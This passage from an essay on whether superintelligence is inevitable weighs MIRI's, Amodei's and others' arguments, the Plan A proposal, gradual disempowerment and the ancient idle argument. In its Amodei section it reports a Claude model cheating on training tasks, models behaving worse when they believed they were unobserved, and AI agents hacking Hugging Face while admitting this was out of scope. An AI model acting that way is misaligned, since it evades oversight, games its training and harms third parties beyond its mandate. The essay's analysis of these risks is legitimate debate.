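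Safe superintelligence may still be possible. MIRI expects that AI could in principle be built without these defects, but thinks that learning how could take several generations of researchers. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing, he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances. People could therefore escape the outcome by not building the machine or by first learning to build it differently, and a ban serves both purposes. Ethics Unwrapped reports that the book calls the situation "not hopeless" because nobody has built a superintelligence yet.

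Yudkowsky and Soares also expect someone to build superintelligence eventually. Together with their conditional claim, this would make doom certain only if superintelligence were built while methods were still like today's, and a ban is meant to delay it. MIRI's estimate of the danger is also conditional. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do *not* respond aggressively, so anyone who quotes that figure as a reason to give up is ignoring the condition.

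*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments that understood the danger would have no reason to race. That agrees with Grace's model, in which nobody gains by building once the chance of disaster is above 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death might take the gamble.

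Kraus objects that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned superintelligence would really defeat humanity, or what people will do before one exists. Evolution had no engineers who could stop it, test the results and make changes. A machine that wanted to take over might also fail, especially if companies guarded its code well and used other AI systems to watch it. These doubts make extreme confidence hard to justify. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If doom requires three things to go wrong, each would need a probability of about 99.8%, given the ones before it, to produce that figure. At 90% each, the total is 73%. (Multiplying like this can also mislead in the other direction, since a world that survived one superintelligence might go on to build others.)

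Kraus also finds the book's illustrative story unrealistic. In the story, an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis gets no real safety testing, and there is no meaningful AI regulation. By the time a real proof was made with AI, in November 2026, some weak protections existed: companies routinely tested their models, and California and New York had passed laws requiring some openness about safety.

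### Ranking actions when survival looks unlikely

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a half-joking post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that survival was "unattainable", but he still thought some actions were better than others. In his view, it is better for researchers to warn a company that its AI is dangerous and be ignored than for nobody to notice the danger. It is better still if two companies heed the warning, even if a third goes ahead.

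He measured dignity by the log-odds of humanity's survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the log-odds are

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The measure gives very different values to changes that look alike as percentages:

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 0.70 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 point | 0.04 |
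| 50% to 60% | 10 points | 0.41 |

Log-odds are useful near zero because they keep small differences visible. A project that doubled the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% would seem to do nothing if the figures were rounded to the nearest percent. Log-odds also show how contributions add up. Seven projects that each doubled the odds would together raise a 1% chance of survival to about 56%, although the first would raise it by only about one percentage point.

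Expected value multiplies the worth of an outcome by its probability, so a one-point rise in the chance of survival is worth the same anywhere on the scale. Going from 50% to 60% is therefore worth ten times as much as going from 1% to 2%, even though the second change is the larger gain in log-odds. Both measures still favor the same action for someone who knows the present chance of survival and the exact effect of each action, because whatever raises the probability most also raises the log-odds most.

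Measuring gains in log-odds rather than probability can matter when someone is unsure how bad things are. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. One plan would raise the 1% to 2%, another would raise the 50% to 55%, and neither would help in the other case. The first plan has the larger average gain in log-odds, 0.35 to 0.10. But it adds only half a percentage point to the overall chance of survival, while the second adds two and a half. Someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second. Averaging the probabilities before taking log-odds avoids the mistake.

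Yudkowsky doesn't use log-odds to decide how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed closer to 50%, and that such times matter more. This is expected-value reasoning, since an effort that adds 0.04 to the log-odds raises the chance of survival by one percentage point when that chance is 50%, but by only about a twenty-fifth of a point when it is 1%. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the goal of raising the log-odds for the sake of argument, but thinks that talk of dying with dignity would weaken people's motivation to pursue it.

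### Does the danger depend on how people build it?

Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He rejects the argument that, because power helps with almost any task, training must produce a hunger for power. He considers this a vague conceptual argument mistaken for a proof. It assumes a machine that pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, but Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb many humanlike motives and characters from the text they train on. Later training mostly selects among these characters. If he is right, the result depends heavily on what the trainers do.

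He gives an example from Anthropic's training environments. Researchers told a Claude model not to cheat on its tasks. It cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environment. Changing one instruction changed how the model behaved overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training by itself leads to bad results.

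But the researchers could fix the problem only because they had noticed it. Amodei admits that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested, and that a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Großmann quotes a message in which one agent acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but proposed to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

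Amodei proposes four defences: better training of a model's character, tools for inspecting its internal workings, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and laws to bind careless companies. His aim for 2026 was a Claude that "almost never" goes against the spirit of its written principles. Yampolskiy regards "almost never" as conceding the argument. It might be good enough if the remaining failures were small and people could correct them. Amodei's optimism is most open to challenge here from Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect methods that work on weaker systems to fail on the first one strong enough to take over. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sudden change, and if capabilities grow gradually, each generation of AI could help to make the next one safer. All the evidence so far comes from systems too weak to take over, so it can't show which view is right.

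Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Taken literally, the two descriptions conflict, since a self-fulfilling belief ends up true. He presumably means that doom is avoidable now but that enough people could make it unavoidable by giving up. That can happen only if their efforts would have made a difference, which believers in inevitable doom deny. Yampolskiy raised a similar worry in 2020, that pessimism might drive researchers away from AI safety. Yudkowsky, though, came close to despair and still went on to campaign for a ban. He thinks nobody can yet make powerful AI safe but that people can prevent it from arriving, whereas Amodei thinks its arrival is unstoppable and that people can make it safe.

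## The case that the outcome is still open

Yudkowsky and Amodei both think the outcome is at least partly open, but they disagree about what people can still choose. The strong view, closer to Yudkowsky's, is that people need not build superintelligence at all. The moderate view, closer to Amodei's, is that somebody will build it, but people can still influence when it arrives, which technologies come before it, who owns it and what safeguards it has.

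The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defends the strong view in *The choice before us* (2025), the last chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*. He calls the inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". He wants hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at about the human level. People could lift these limits later if they had strong safety guarantees and had debated the question worldwide.

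These limits would still allow transformative AI. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that even if AI stopped improving today, it would change the world over the next 20 years as much as the internet did. So the strong view applies only to superintelligence.

### Few companies, few chips, few people

Governments may be able to prevent superintelligence because, as Borretti points out, frontier AI is not something a lone genius could build on a laptop. Each small advance costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and he counts only two companies that can make one, both in the same city, though Google is a third. The same few researchers move from company to company, taking the same methods with them. Drago recounts that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another 500 million before he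 accepted.

The chips come from even fewer places. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design them, and only a few factories can produce them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. A government that wanted to control frontier AI would therefore need to watch only a small number of large sites. Borretti thinks the spread of nuclear weapons would once have been much easier to call inevitable, because even a country as poor as North Korea can build them.

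This is a good argument that people *could* stop superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the people who control those sites want to, and two countries are enough for a race. The argument also gets weaker with time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $280 million in ten years, and better training methods would lower the price further. Alexander thinks that halting this decline entirely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Concentration therefore gives governments a period in which control is fairly easy, and anyone who wants a permanent ban needs a plan for after that period.

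Borretti also has to explain why anyone would give up so much money. Some people compare superintelligence to a trillion-dollar bill on the ground that somebody is bound to pick up. He replies that the wealth would not be ours, because people would lose control of the machines that produced it. That should persuade anyone who shares his fear, but an investor who thinks the danger is small would still fund the technology.

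### "Eventually" and "now"

Even if somebody is bound to build superintelligence within the next thousand years, Borretti's objection to building it now for that reason still applies. The argument for building it now needs another premise, such as that the date makes no difference. But the date could make a large difference. If the chance of disaster were 20% now and 5% after thirty more years of research, waiting would avoid most of the danger even if superintelligence were still built eventually.

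Other premises are more plausible. Barnett and colleagues say that delay would postpone medical cures, and Amodei fears that an authoritarian state would build superintelligence first. Those are real reasons to hurry, but they would be just as strong if superintelligence were avoidable.

If superintelligence will eventually arrive, the value of delaying it depends on what the extra years bring, since a delay doesn't remove the whole danger as permanent prevention would. Anyone who accepts that it will arrive should therefore ask how to use those years.

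### Choosing what comes first

In an essay in Prospect, the economist Daron Acemoglu writes that talk of AGI leaves out the word "choice". He argues that people can still decide whether to pursue AGI or tools for human use, automate tasks or expand what workers can do, and rely on huge all-purpose models or specialised ones.

People can also choose to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first, an approach called differential technological development. Drago's main example is solar power, which governments supported for decades before it could compete with coal. Max Roser reports in *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (Our World in Data, 2020) that, in 2019 prices, a watt of solar panel capacity cost $1,865 in 1956, $106 in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019. The first important buyers were space programmes, which had few other ways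 to power a satellite. Later, countries such as Germany and Japan paid people to install panels.

Those purchases mattered because solar panels follow a learning curve. Each time the total capacity ever installed doubled, the price fell by about 20%. After *d* doublings, a starting price *P* becomes

*P* × 0.8^*d*

Ten doublings, which multiply capacity about a thousandfold, cut the price by 89%. Coal plants showed no such trend. Roser gives these average costs of electricity from new plants, in dollars per megawatt-hour before subsidies:

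| Type of plant | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 359 | 40 |
| Onshore wind | 135 | 41 |
| Coal | 111 | 109 |
| Nuclear | 123 | 155 |

Research and cheaper silicon, as well as subsidies, lowered the price of solar panels, and people bought more panels partly because they were getting cheaper. Still, panels would surely have taken longer to become cheap if nobody had paid for them while they were expensive.

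However, solar power arrived after the danger. It became cheap after two centuries of burning coal, and coal use in 2024 was still about as high as it had ever been. Drago puts renewables at close to half of electricity production, but they produce about a third of the world's electricity. The higher figure is closer to their share of generating capacity.

Drago hopes that AI that assists workers can follow a similar curve. He expects it to have more customers than AI that replaces workers, which would let its makers improve it faster. But solar plants and coal plants sell the same electricity, so solar only had to become cheaper. An employer who wants a task done without an employee won't get that from an assistant, however good or cheap it becomes.

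Differential development looks easier where the protective technology doesn't have to compete with the dangerous one for customers. One example is devices for checking what a rival's data centres are doing, which nobody has to choose over AI. Someone does have to pay for them early, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the first ones would cost less than $10 billion in total and might add 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre.

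### QWERTY and the abolition of slavery

Decisions about what comes first would matter little if later events always undid them. Path dependence is the lasting influence of early choices or accidents on later outcomes. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) uses two concepts that help measure it. *Persistence* is how long a state of affairs lasts once it begins. *Contingency* is how much that state depended on a particular event, rather than being likely to arise anyway.

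Suppose a government passes a law that lasts 100 years, but another government would have passed the same law ten years later if the first had not. The law's persistence is 100 years, and its contingency is 0.1 because only a tenth of that time depended on the first government. Multiplying the two shows that the first government made a difference of 10 years. Technological determinists deny that inventions have much contingency, though they can accept that inventions have enormous persistence.

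The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David argued that a key layout from the 1870s survived because offices bought machines that typists already knew how to use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which Dvorak's layout was so much faster that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days of work. If those results are right, the world still uses a worse keyboard because of a historical accident.

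Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found the Navy's evidence poor. The Navy had not compared the two groups of typists on equal terms, and Dvorak himself had probably been involved in the study. In a more careful 1956 government test, typists needed more than 25 days of training just to regain their old speed on the new layout. When a group of QWERTY typists then got extra training too, they improved more than the Dvorak group. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that if another keyboard were much better, somebody would have made money by switching.

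They seem to be right about the Navy study, but a good deal of the case for path dependence still holds. They dispute that QWERTY is much worse than the alternatives, but everyone agrees that a layout from the 1870s is still in use. If several layouts were about equally good, competition could not have determined which one prevailed, and early events did.

Buyers will abandon an AI design if they can gain a lot by switching, but an early choice might last if they would gain little. Two designs could be almost equally useful to their buyers but very different for everyone else, for example if one were much easier to inspect or correct. Buyers would then have no strong reason to replace whichever design became the standard first, whether it was the safer or the more dangerous one.

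Moral choices can also persist, even when they are costly. MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery, which had existed in most large societies for thousands of years. Drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he gives much of the credit to a campaign that began with a few Quakers. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, later paid slave owners £20 million to free the people they held, and spent decades suppressing the trade of other countries. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the trade cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

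The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that economic decline in the Caribbean had made abolition convenient. Seymour Drescher later showed that the plantations were still doing well when Britain acted. Almost every other country abolished slavery too, which looks like convergence and is harder for MacAskill to explain. But Britain pushed many of them into it with treaties and warships, so their decisions were not independent. MacAskill concludes that slavery might well have lasted into the industrial age. Abolition was easier for Britain because it was the leading naval power and could bear the cost without a rival overtaking it.

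### A plan for 2040

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors tried to show in detail how governments could use the choices that remain. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries behave as they realistically would. Kokotajlo's group offers it as a recommendation and does not expect events to go this way. As *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Astral Codex Ten describe it, the plan has five stages:

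1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing. They declare what computing power they have, and training of new models pauses while they negotiate.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all chips into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips that already exist.
3. AI companies publish their research on how to train models. They keep the finished models private, because a secret project could exploit those and anyone could remove their safeguards.
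4. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again, with AI at the level of the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.
5. Around 2040, once they are confident that they have succeeded, they give AI the final say over a few matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Without the deal, the AI Futures Project has it arriving in 2030.

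This is slower than the race it replaces, but the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend" from the government.

If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. The plan therefore places new data centres where the other side could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its chips rather than let its rival have them. Nobody has tried such an arrangement, and a government close to superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips running. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, accepts that building the new data centres makes sense only if this threat is reliable.

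Plan A takes seriously a complete halt to AI development, which it calls Plan S, but predicts that it would collapse within about a decade. Alexander, who contributed some writing to Plan A, notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties on American and Russian weapons lasted about thirty. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also reach superintelligence in secret after somewhat more than ten years. While people wait for safer AI, they remain exposed to other dangers that AI could help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

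An invented example shows how this last consideration limits a delay. Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that each year of preparation cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. Suppose also that each year of waiting carries a 0.2% chance of some other catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented. The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk and adds only 0.2. After about 22 years, the AI risk has fallen to 2%, and waiting longer gains nothing because another year would add as much risk as it removes. If preparation cut the remaining risk by only a twentieth each year, it would be worth waiting about 31 years. Alexander also thinks the right delay is decades, not centuries.

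Borretti dislikes Plan A's ending, in which people hand the world over to AI. He thinks AI safety researchers assume that superintelligence is both inevitable and wonderful if it goes right, and so never consider refusing it. That isn't quite fair to Plan A, which says that people who expect an international deal to be stable should lean towards Plan S, and which allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody learns how to make superintelligence safe. Plan A and Borretti disagree partly about how long a treaty can last, and partly about whether a safe superintelligence would be worth having.

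Some readers objected that tracking every AI chip would require a global surveillance state. Alexander answers that the rules resemble those for medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. He is right about registration and inspections, but the chips would eventually also have a switch that lets a foreign government turn them off, which no medicine has.

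Semafor wrote that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale", because it needs leaders who set aside politics and greed. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's own authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%, and that even then Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Those figures imply about a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

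### Does competition wear choices away?

Kulveit hopes that humanity might learn to steer its technology, but has also described how humanity might lose the control it has now, even if no AI tries to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI could fill those roles, a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People who had lost economic power would find it harder to defend their political power, and vice versa.

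Competition pushes people to hand authority to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that replace human managers with AI to avoid falling behind, although nobody set out to give up authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this could begin before AI works alone, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people without AI even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

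This is the most serious objection to the moderate view, because any safeguard that slows growth puts whoever keeps it at a disadvantage. Imagine that half of an economy consists of firms that keep people in charge and grow by 25% a year, while the other half hands its decisions to AI and grows by 30%. After fifty years, the firms with people in charge would make up only about 12% of the economy, even though nobody would have chosen that result and no single firm could have prevented it.

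But in the same example, a government could keep the two halves equal with an annual levy of just under 4% on the faster firms' assets. Competition gradually eliminates a choice only if nobody can impose the same cost on the competitors. The levy would have to apply in every competing country, though, and the people who imposed it would have to keep their power for as long as it was needed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, argues that people could probably prevent disempowerment. Even if people no longer earned wages, some would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax any income AIs earned. Only a few countries and a few dozen leaders would have to cooperate, and with honest AI advisers they would see the danger coming. The process would also be slow enough for people to respond as problems appeared. The response estimates that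 the disempowerment of *everyone* is about a tenth as likely as either a few people seizing nearly all power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

This is a good reply on behalf of the few dozen leaders, but if a small group owns everything, nearly everyone else has lost the ability to choose. Ownership also depends on courts and governments, which are among the institutions that might stop serving people. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* questions the hope that AI advisers will solve the problem. Whether they would help depends on how people came to have them and whom they serve. If companies and states had already drifted away from human interests, the advisers they built might have too.

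Borretti reaches a similar conclusion about the citizen's dividend. A state that didn't need its people's work would have little reason to keep paying them, and he thinks no law could hold it to its promise. He infers that people must refuse superintelligence while they still can. If he is right, the moderate view fails, because the choices it relies on would not last. His own proposal is also vulnerable to competition, since rivals could gain by breaking a ban. But the ban would have to hold while governments still depended on human workers and taxpayers, and while frontier AI still depended on a handful of chip factories.

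## Whether inaction follows from either premise

Someone who thinks that transformative AI is inevitable or impossible still needs an argument that this belief justifies doing nothing. The usual argument is more than two thousand years old and was originally about a sick man deciding whether to call a doctor.

### The idle argument

Cicero, in *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, says that philosophers called it the *argos logos*, or idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would live "a life of absolute inaction". Origen, in *Against Celsus*, gives nearly the same version almost three centuries later and calls it a quibble, fit for talking a patient out of seeing a physician. It goes like this:

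1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoics held that an unbroken chain of causes fixes everything that happens. To show that this belief in fate leads to an absurd conclusion, critics posed a dilemma: if a patient is going to recover, the doctor is unnecessary, and if not, the doctor is useless.

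Cicero points out that the argument can be made without fate, by replacing "it is fated that you will recover" with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover". This version is harder to escape because it seems to rely on logic alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Aristotle is usually read as denying that statements such as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" are true or false in advance. The sceptic Carneades answered more simply that a statement about the future is true because of what later happens, and its truth doesn't make anything happen. If a doctor cures a patient in June, "you will recover" was already true in May, but the doctor still did the curing. Likewise, "superintelligence will arrive" may be true today without its truth causing superintelligence to arrive.

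### Chrysippus's reply

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate and had to answer the argument without giving up that belief. Cicero reports that he divided facts into simple ones, which will come about whatever a person does, and ones that are fated together with something else. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because he is fated to do that too. Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent, so if he is fated to wrestle, he is also fated to have one. Similarly, a patient who is fated to recover may also be fated to call the doctor.

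Origen parodied the idle argument in a passage that Soto (2024) quotes in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*. In the parody, if you are fated to have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman, and if you are fated not to, you won't have them either way, so there is no point in sleeping with one. This has the same form as the idle argument, but nobody would accept the conclusion.

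Illness is a harder case than wrestling or fatherhood, because people sometimes recover without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, takes Chrysippus to mean that an outcome is fated together with whatever causes actually bring it about. On that reading, a patient can't use logic to determine whether the doctor matters. The patient has to ask what would happen without one, which is a medical question.

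*Brennan Chapter 16*, Bailly's course notes on Stoicism, quotes another of Chrysippus's examples. Someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without taking a punch. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to drop his guard because of this, since the prediction was based on how well he guards himself. A forecast that AI will turn out well may likewise assume that many people will work to make it safe, and they would be foolish to stop because of the forecast.

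### Does the reply give anyone a reason to act?

The philosopher Tad Brennan thinks Chrysippus's reply fails. In Bailly's summary, Brennan compares the patient to someone trapped in a rocket heading for the sun. It doesn't help the passenger to learn that the rocket is also fated to cross the orbits of Venus and Mercury on the way. Those crossings are as fixed as the crash, and on the Stoic view the call to the doctor is just as fixed.

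But the passenger can't affect where the rocket goes, while calling a doctor may well affect whether the patient recovers. The orbit crossings merely happen on the way to the sun. Brennan's comparison works only if no doctor could treat the patient's illness.

His other objection is more troubling. People hardly ever know that an act is necessary for what they want. In Hildebrandt's example, a bystander who sees a child drowning can't be sure that jumping in will matter, because someone else might save the child or the child might grab a log. Brennan argues that if the outcome is already settled, it makes no sense to choose the act most likely to save the child, because nobody can change how likely the rescue is.

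To choose, though, the bystander only needs to compare what would probably happen with and without jumping in. Determinism doesn't interfere with that comparison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even if earlier causes settled that a patient would seek treatment and recover, it can still be true that the patient would have died without treatment. Even without knowing what is fated, the bystander knows that a child in a pond is more likely to live if somebody goes in.

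Brennan also compares fate to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Scientists who can predict people's choices almost perfectly offer someone a closed box, or the same box plus $1,000. They have already put $1 million in the box if they predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing if they predicted otherwise. Since the $1 million is already either there or not, taking the extra $1,000 seems to cost nothing, but nearly everyone who takes it finds the box empty. In Brennan's comparison, fate has already determined whether the box is full, and being lazy is like taking the $1,000.

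People still disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, but a patient can decide whether to call a doctor without settling that. The puzzle depends on the scientists filling the box before the person chooses, so the choice can't cause the money to be there. A patient, however, recovers after calling the doctor, and often because of the call.

A patient who accepts the idle argument and stays in bed to save the doctor's fee is also inconsistent. The patient thinks that keeping the money depends on staying in bed, but by the idle argument it doesn't, since the patient is either fated to have the money next week or not. Bailly remarks that the argument could be used to encourage effort as well as laziness. It supports laziness only if one assumes that recovery is fixed while comfort and money still depend on what the patient does.

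Soto argues that Chrysippus explains how acts are connected to outcomes but not why a believer in fate would feel moved to act. That seems true, and Chrysippus's reply won't much comfort a person who has lost heart because every choice has earlier causes. But the idle argument is that the doctor makes no difference, and Chrysippus did answer that.

### "It will happen" and "it will happen whatever I do"

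In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) discusses a version of this argument that was popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. People reasoned that when the siren sounded, they were either going to be killed or not. If they were, any precautions would fail, and if they weren't, precautions were unnecessary.

Dummett traces the fault in the fatalist's argument to the word "if". Suppose someone will go to the shelter and will survive only because of it. The fatalist starts from "you will not be killed" and infers "if you take no precautions, you will not be killed". This is correct in a loose sense of "if", common in logic, in which an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since this person will survive, the second part is true, and so the whole statement is true.

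But "if you take no precautions, you *will* be killed" is also true in the same loose sense, because this person will take precautions and so the "if" part is false. The two statements sound like opposites, yet both are true. The fatalist therefore can't use the first statement to show that precautions are useless, because it can be true even if the shelter is what saves the person's life.

The fatalist could use "if" in the stricter sense, to talk about what *would* happen without precautions. The statement would then show that precautions are useless, but it would no longer follow from the fact that the person will survive. The *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005), on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, points out that one can read the argument so that its premises are true or so that its logic is valid, but not both.

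So the mistake is inferring "it will happen whatever I do" from "it will happen". This mistake is easy to miss with AI because much of the evidence that superintelligence will arrive is evidence about what people will choose. Investors are paying for it, governments are not stopping it, and researchers want to build it. This may be good evidence for a forecast, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would still arrive if those people chose differently.

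### Comparing the wrong cases

A subtler version of the argument does not rely on the claim that an act makes no difference. In an example from the *'Idle Argument' Essay*, a general reasons that if the army is going to win, it is more glorious to win with a small force, and if it is going to lose, a small force means fewer casualties. The general concludes that it is better to attack with a small force. This reasoning compares two ways of winning and two ways of losing, but not winning with a large force and losing with a small one, which may be the real options.

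Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, gives numbers for the air raid. You are at dinner when the siren sounds. Three possibilities are equally likely: a large bomb that would kill you anywhere, a small bomb that would kill you only if you stayed at the table, and no bomb nearby. Surviving is worth 100, dying −100, and the bother of going to the shelter −1.

| Choice | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb | Average |
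|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −101 | 99 | 99 | 32.3 |
| Stay at dinner | −100 | −100 | 100 | −33.3 |

Going to the shelter lowers the chance of death from two thirds to one third, so it is a much better choice than finishing dinner. The fatalist argues for finishing dinner because it is better if you are going to be killed (−100 instead of −101) and also if you are going to survive (100 instead of 99). Both comparisons are correct, but Bledin puts the error in the last step, where the fatalist concludes from them that you should finish dinner. They show what would be best if you knew whether you would die, which doesn't settle what is best when you don't know.

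An AI company's next model may be safe if the company does safety work and dangerous if it doesn't. The company could overlook this possibility and reason that the work is unnecessary if the model is going to be safe and will fail if the model is going to be dangerous, so it may as well save the money.

### What a 95% forecast says about action

People who call superintelligence inevitable often mean that it is very likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that governments will act together to prevent it. If they act, it has a 90% chance of arriving anyway. If they don't, it is certain to arrive. The overall probability is

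0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 100% = 95%

Government action can still matter when the forecast is 95%. In this example, it would raise the chance of avoiding superintelligence from zero to one in ten.

Action could matter far more than that and still be compatible with the same forecast. Let *P* be the overall probability that the outcome arrives and *a* the probability that people act to prevent it. The lowest that the probability of arrival could be if they do act is

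1 − (1 − *P*)/*a*

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. With *P* at 95%, it gives these results:

| Chance that people act | Lowest possible chance of arrival if they do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% |

The last row describes someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence is coming *because* they are 95% sure that nobody will try to stop it. They could consistently believe that any serious attempt would succeed. So a single forecast is of little use to people deciding whether to act. They need the probability of superintelligence if they act and the probability if they don't.

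Those two probabilities also have to describe the *effects* of acting, which records of people who did and didn't act can misrepresent. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have a mild illness and 100 have a severe one. A doctor raises the chance of recovery from 95% to 99% in mild cases and from 20% to 50% in severe ones, but only 10 of the mild patients call a doctor, compared with 90 of the severe ones. Although the doctor helps both groups, about 55% of the patients who call recover, compared with about 88% of those who don't, because the patients who call are sicker to begin with.

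Campaigns against superintelligence might be strongest when it is close, which would make them look useless or even harmful for the same reason. Action can also look effective when it isn't. Suppose that governments act only when advanced chips are scarce, and that scarcity alone lowers the chance of arrival from 100% to 90%. The forecaster would see the same figures as before, but government action would achieve nothing.

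If people might or might not act, an event can have an overall probability of 100% only if its probability is 100% in both cases. The same isn't true of 95%. So someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive, and who thinks governments might try to stop it, has to believe that those governments would fail. Dummett similarly argues that a person who can predict that an event won't happen can't consistently believe that they have the power to bring it about.

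Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive must already have good reason to expect efforts to prevent it to fail, so they can't use that certainty to show that action is useless. The exception is someone who is certain only because they are certain that nobody will act. Their forecast implies nothing about what would happen if somebody did.

### If the arrival of AI really is fixed

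The fatalist inference avoids the idle argument's mistake because it starts from the claim that AI will arrive whatever people choose. That claim is much harder to establish than a forecast. Even if someone established it, the inference would still depend on its other premise, that action has a point only if it can prevent an outcome or is needed to bring it about.

Ordinary life has many counterexamples to that premise. Everybody dies whatever they do, yet people write wills, buy life insurance and give up smoking. Cicero used Socrates' death on a particular day as an example of a simple fact, one that no action can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls this a poor example, because the day of his death depends on what he does. Only the fact that he will die *someday* is simple. Similarly, the arrival of superintelligence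 could be inevitable while its date, owners and safeguards were still undecided.

The Stoics are said to have compared a person under fate to a dog tied to a cart. The dog will go where the cart goes, but it can walk or be dragged, so it has a good reason to walk even if the cart can't be stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Chrysippus meant by this that some outcomes happen whatever people decide.

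If superintelligence is certain to arrive, acts that aim only to prevent it are pointless. A campaign for a permanent ban would fail at its main goal, though it might still be worthwhile if it delayed superintelligence by ten years and people used that time well. Paying to ensure that superintelligence arrives would also be pointless, but paying for it to arrive sooner would not be.

Certainty that superintelligence will arrive strengthens the case for preparing. Suppose a preparation costs $5 million and saves $20 million if superintelligence arrives. It is worth paying for when the chance of arrival is above 25%, and it is worth most when arrival is certain.

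### If it is impossible

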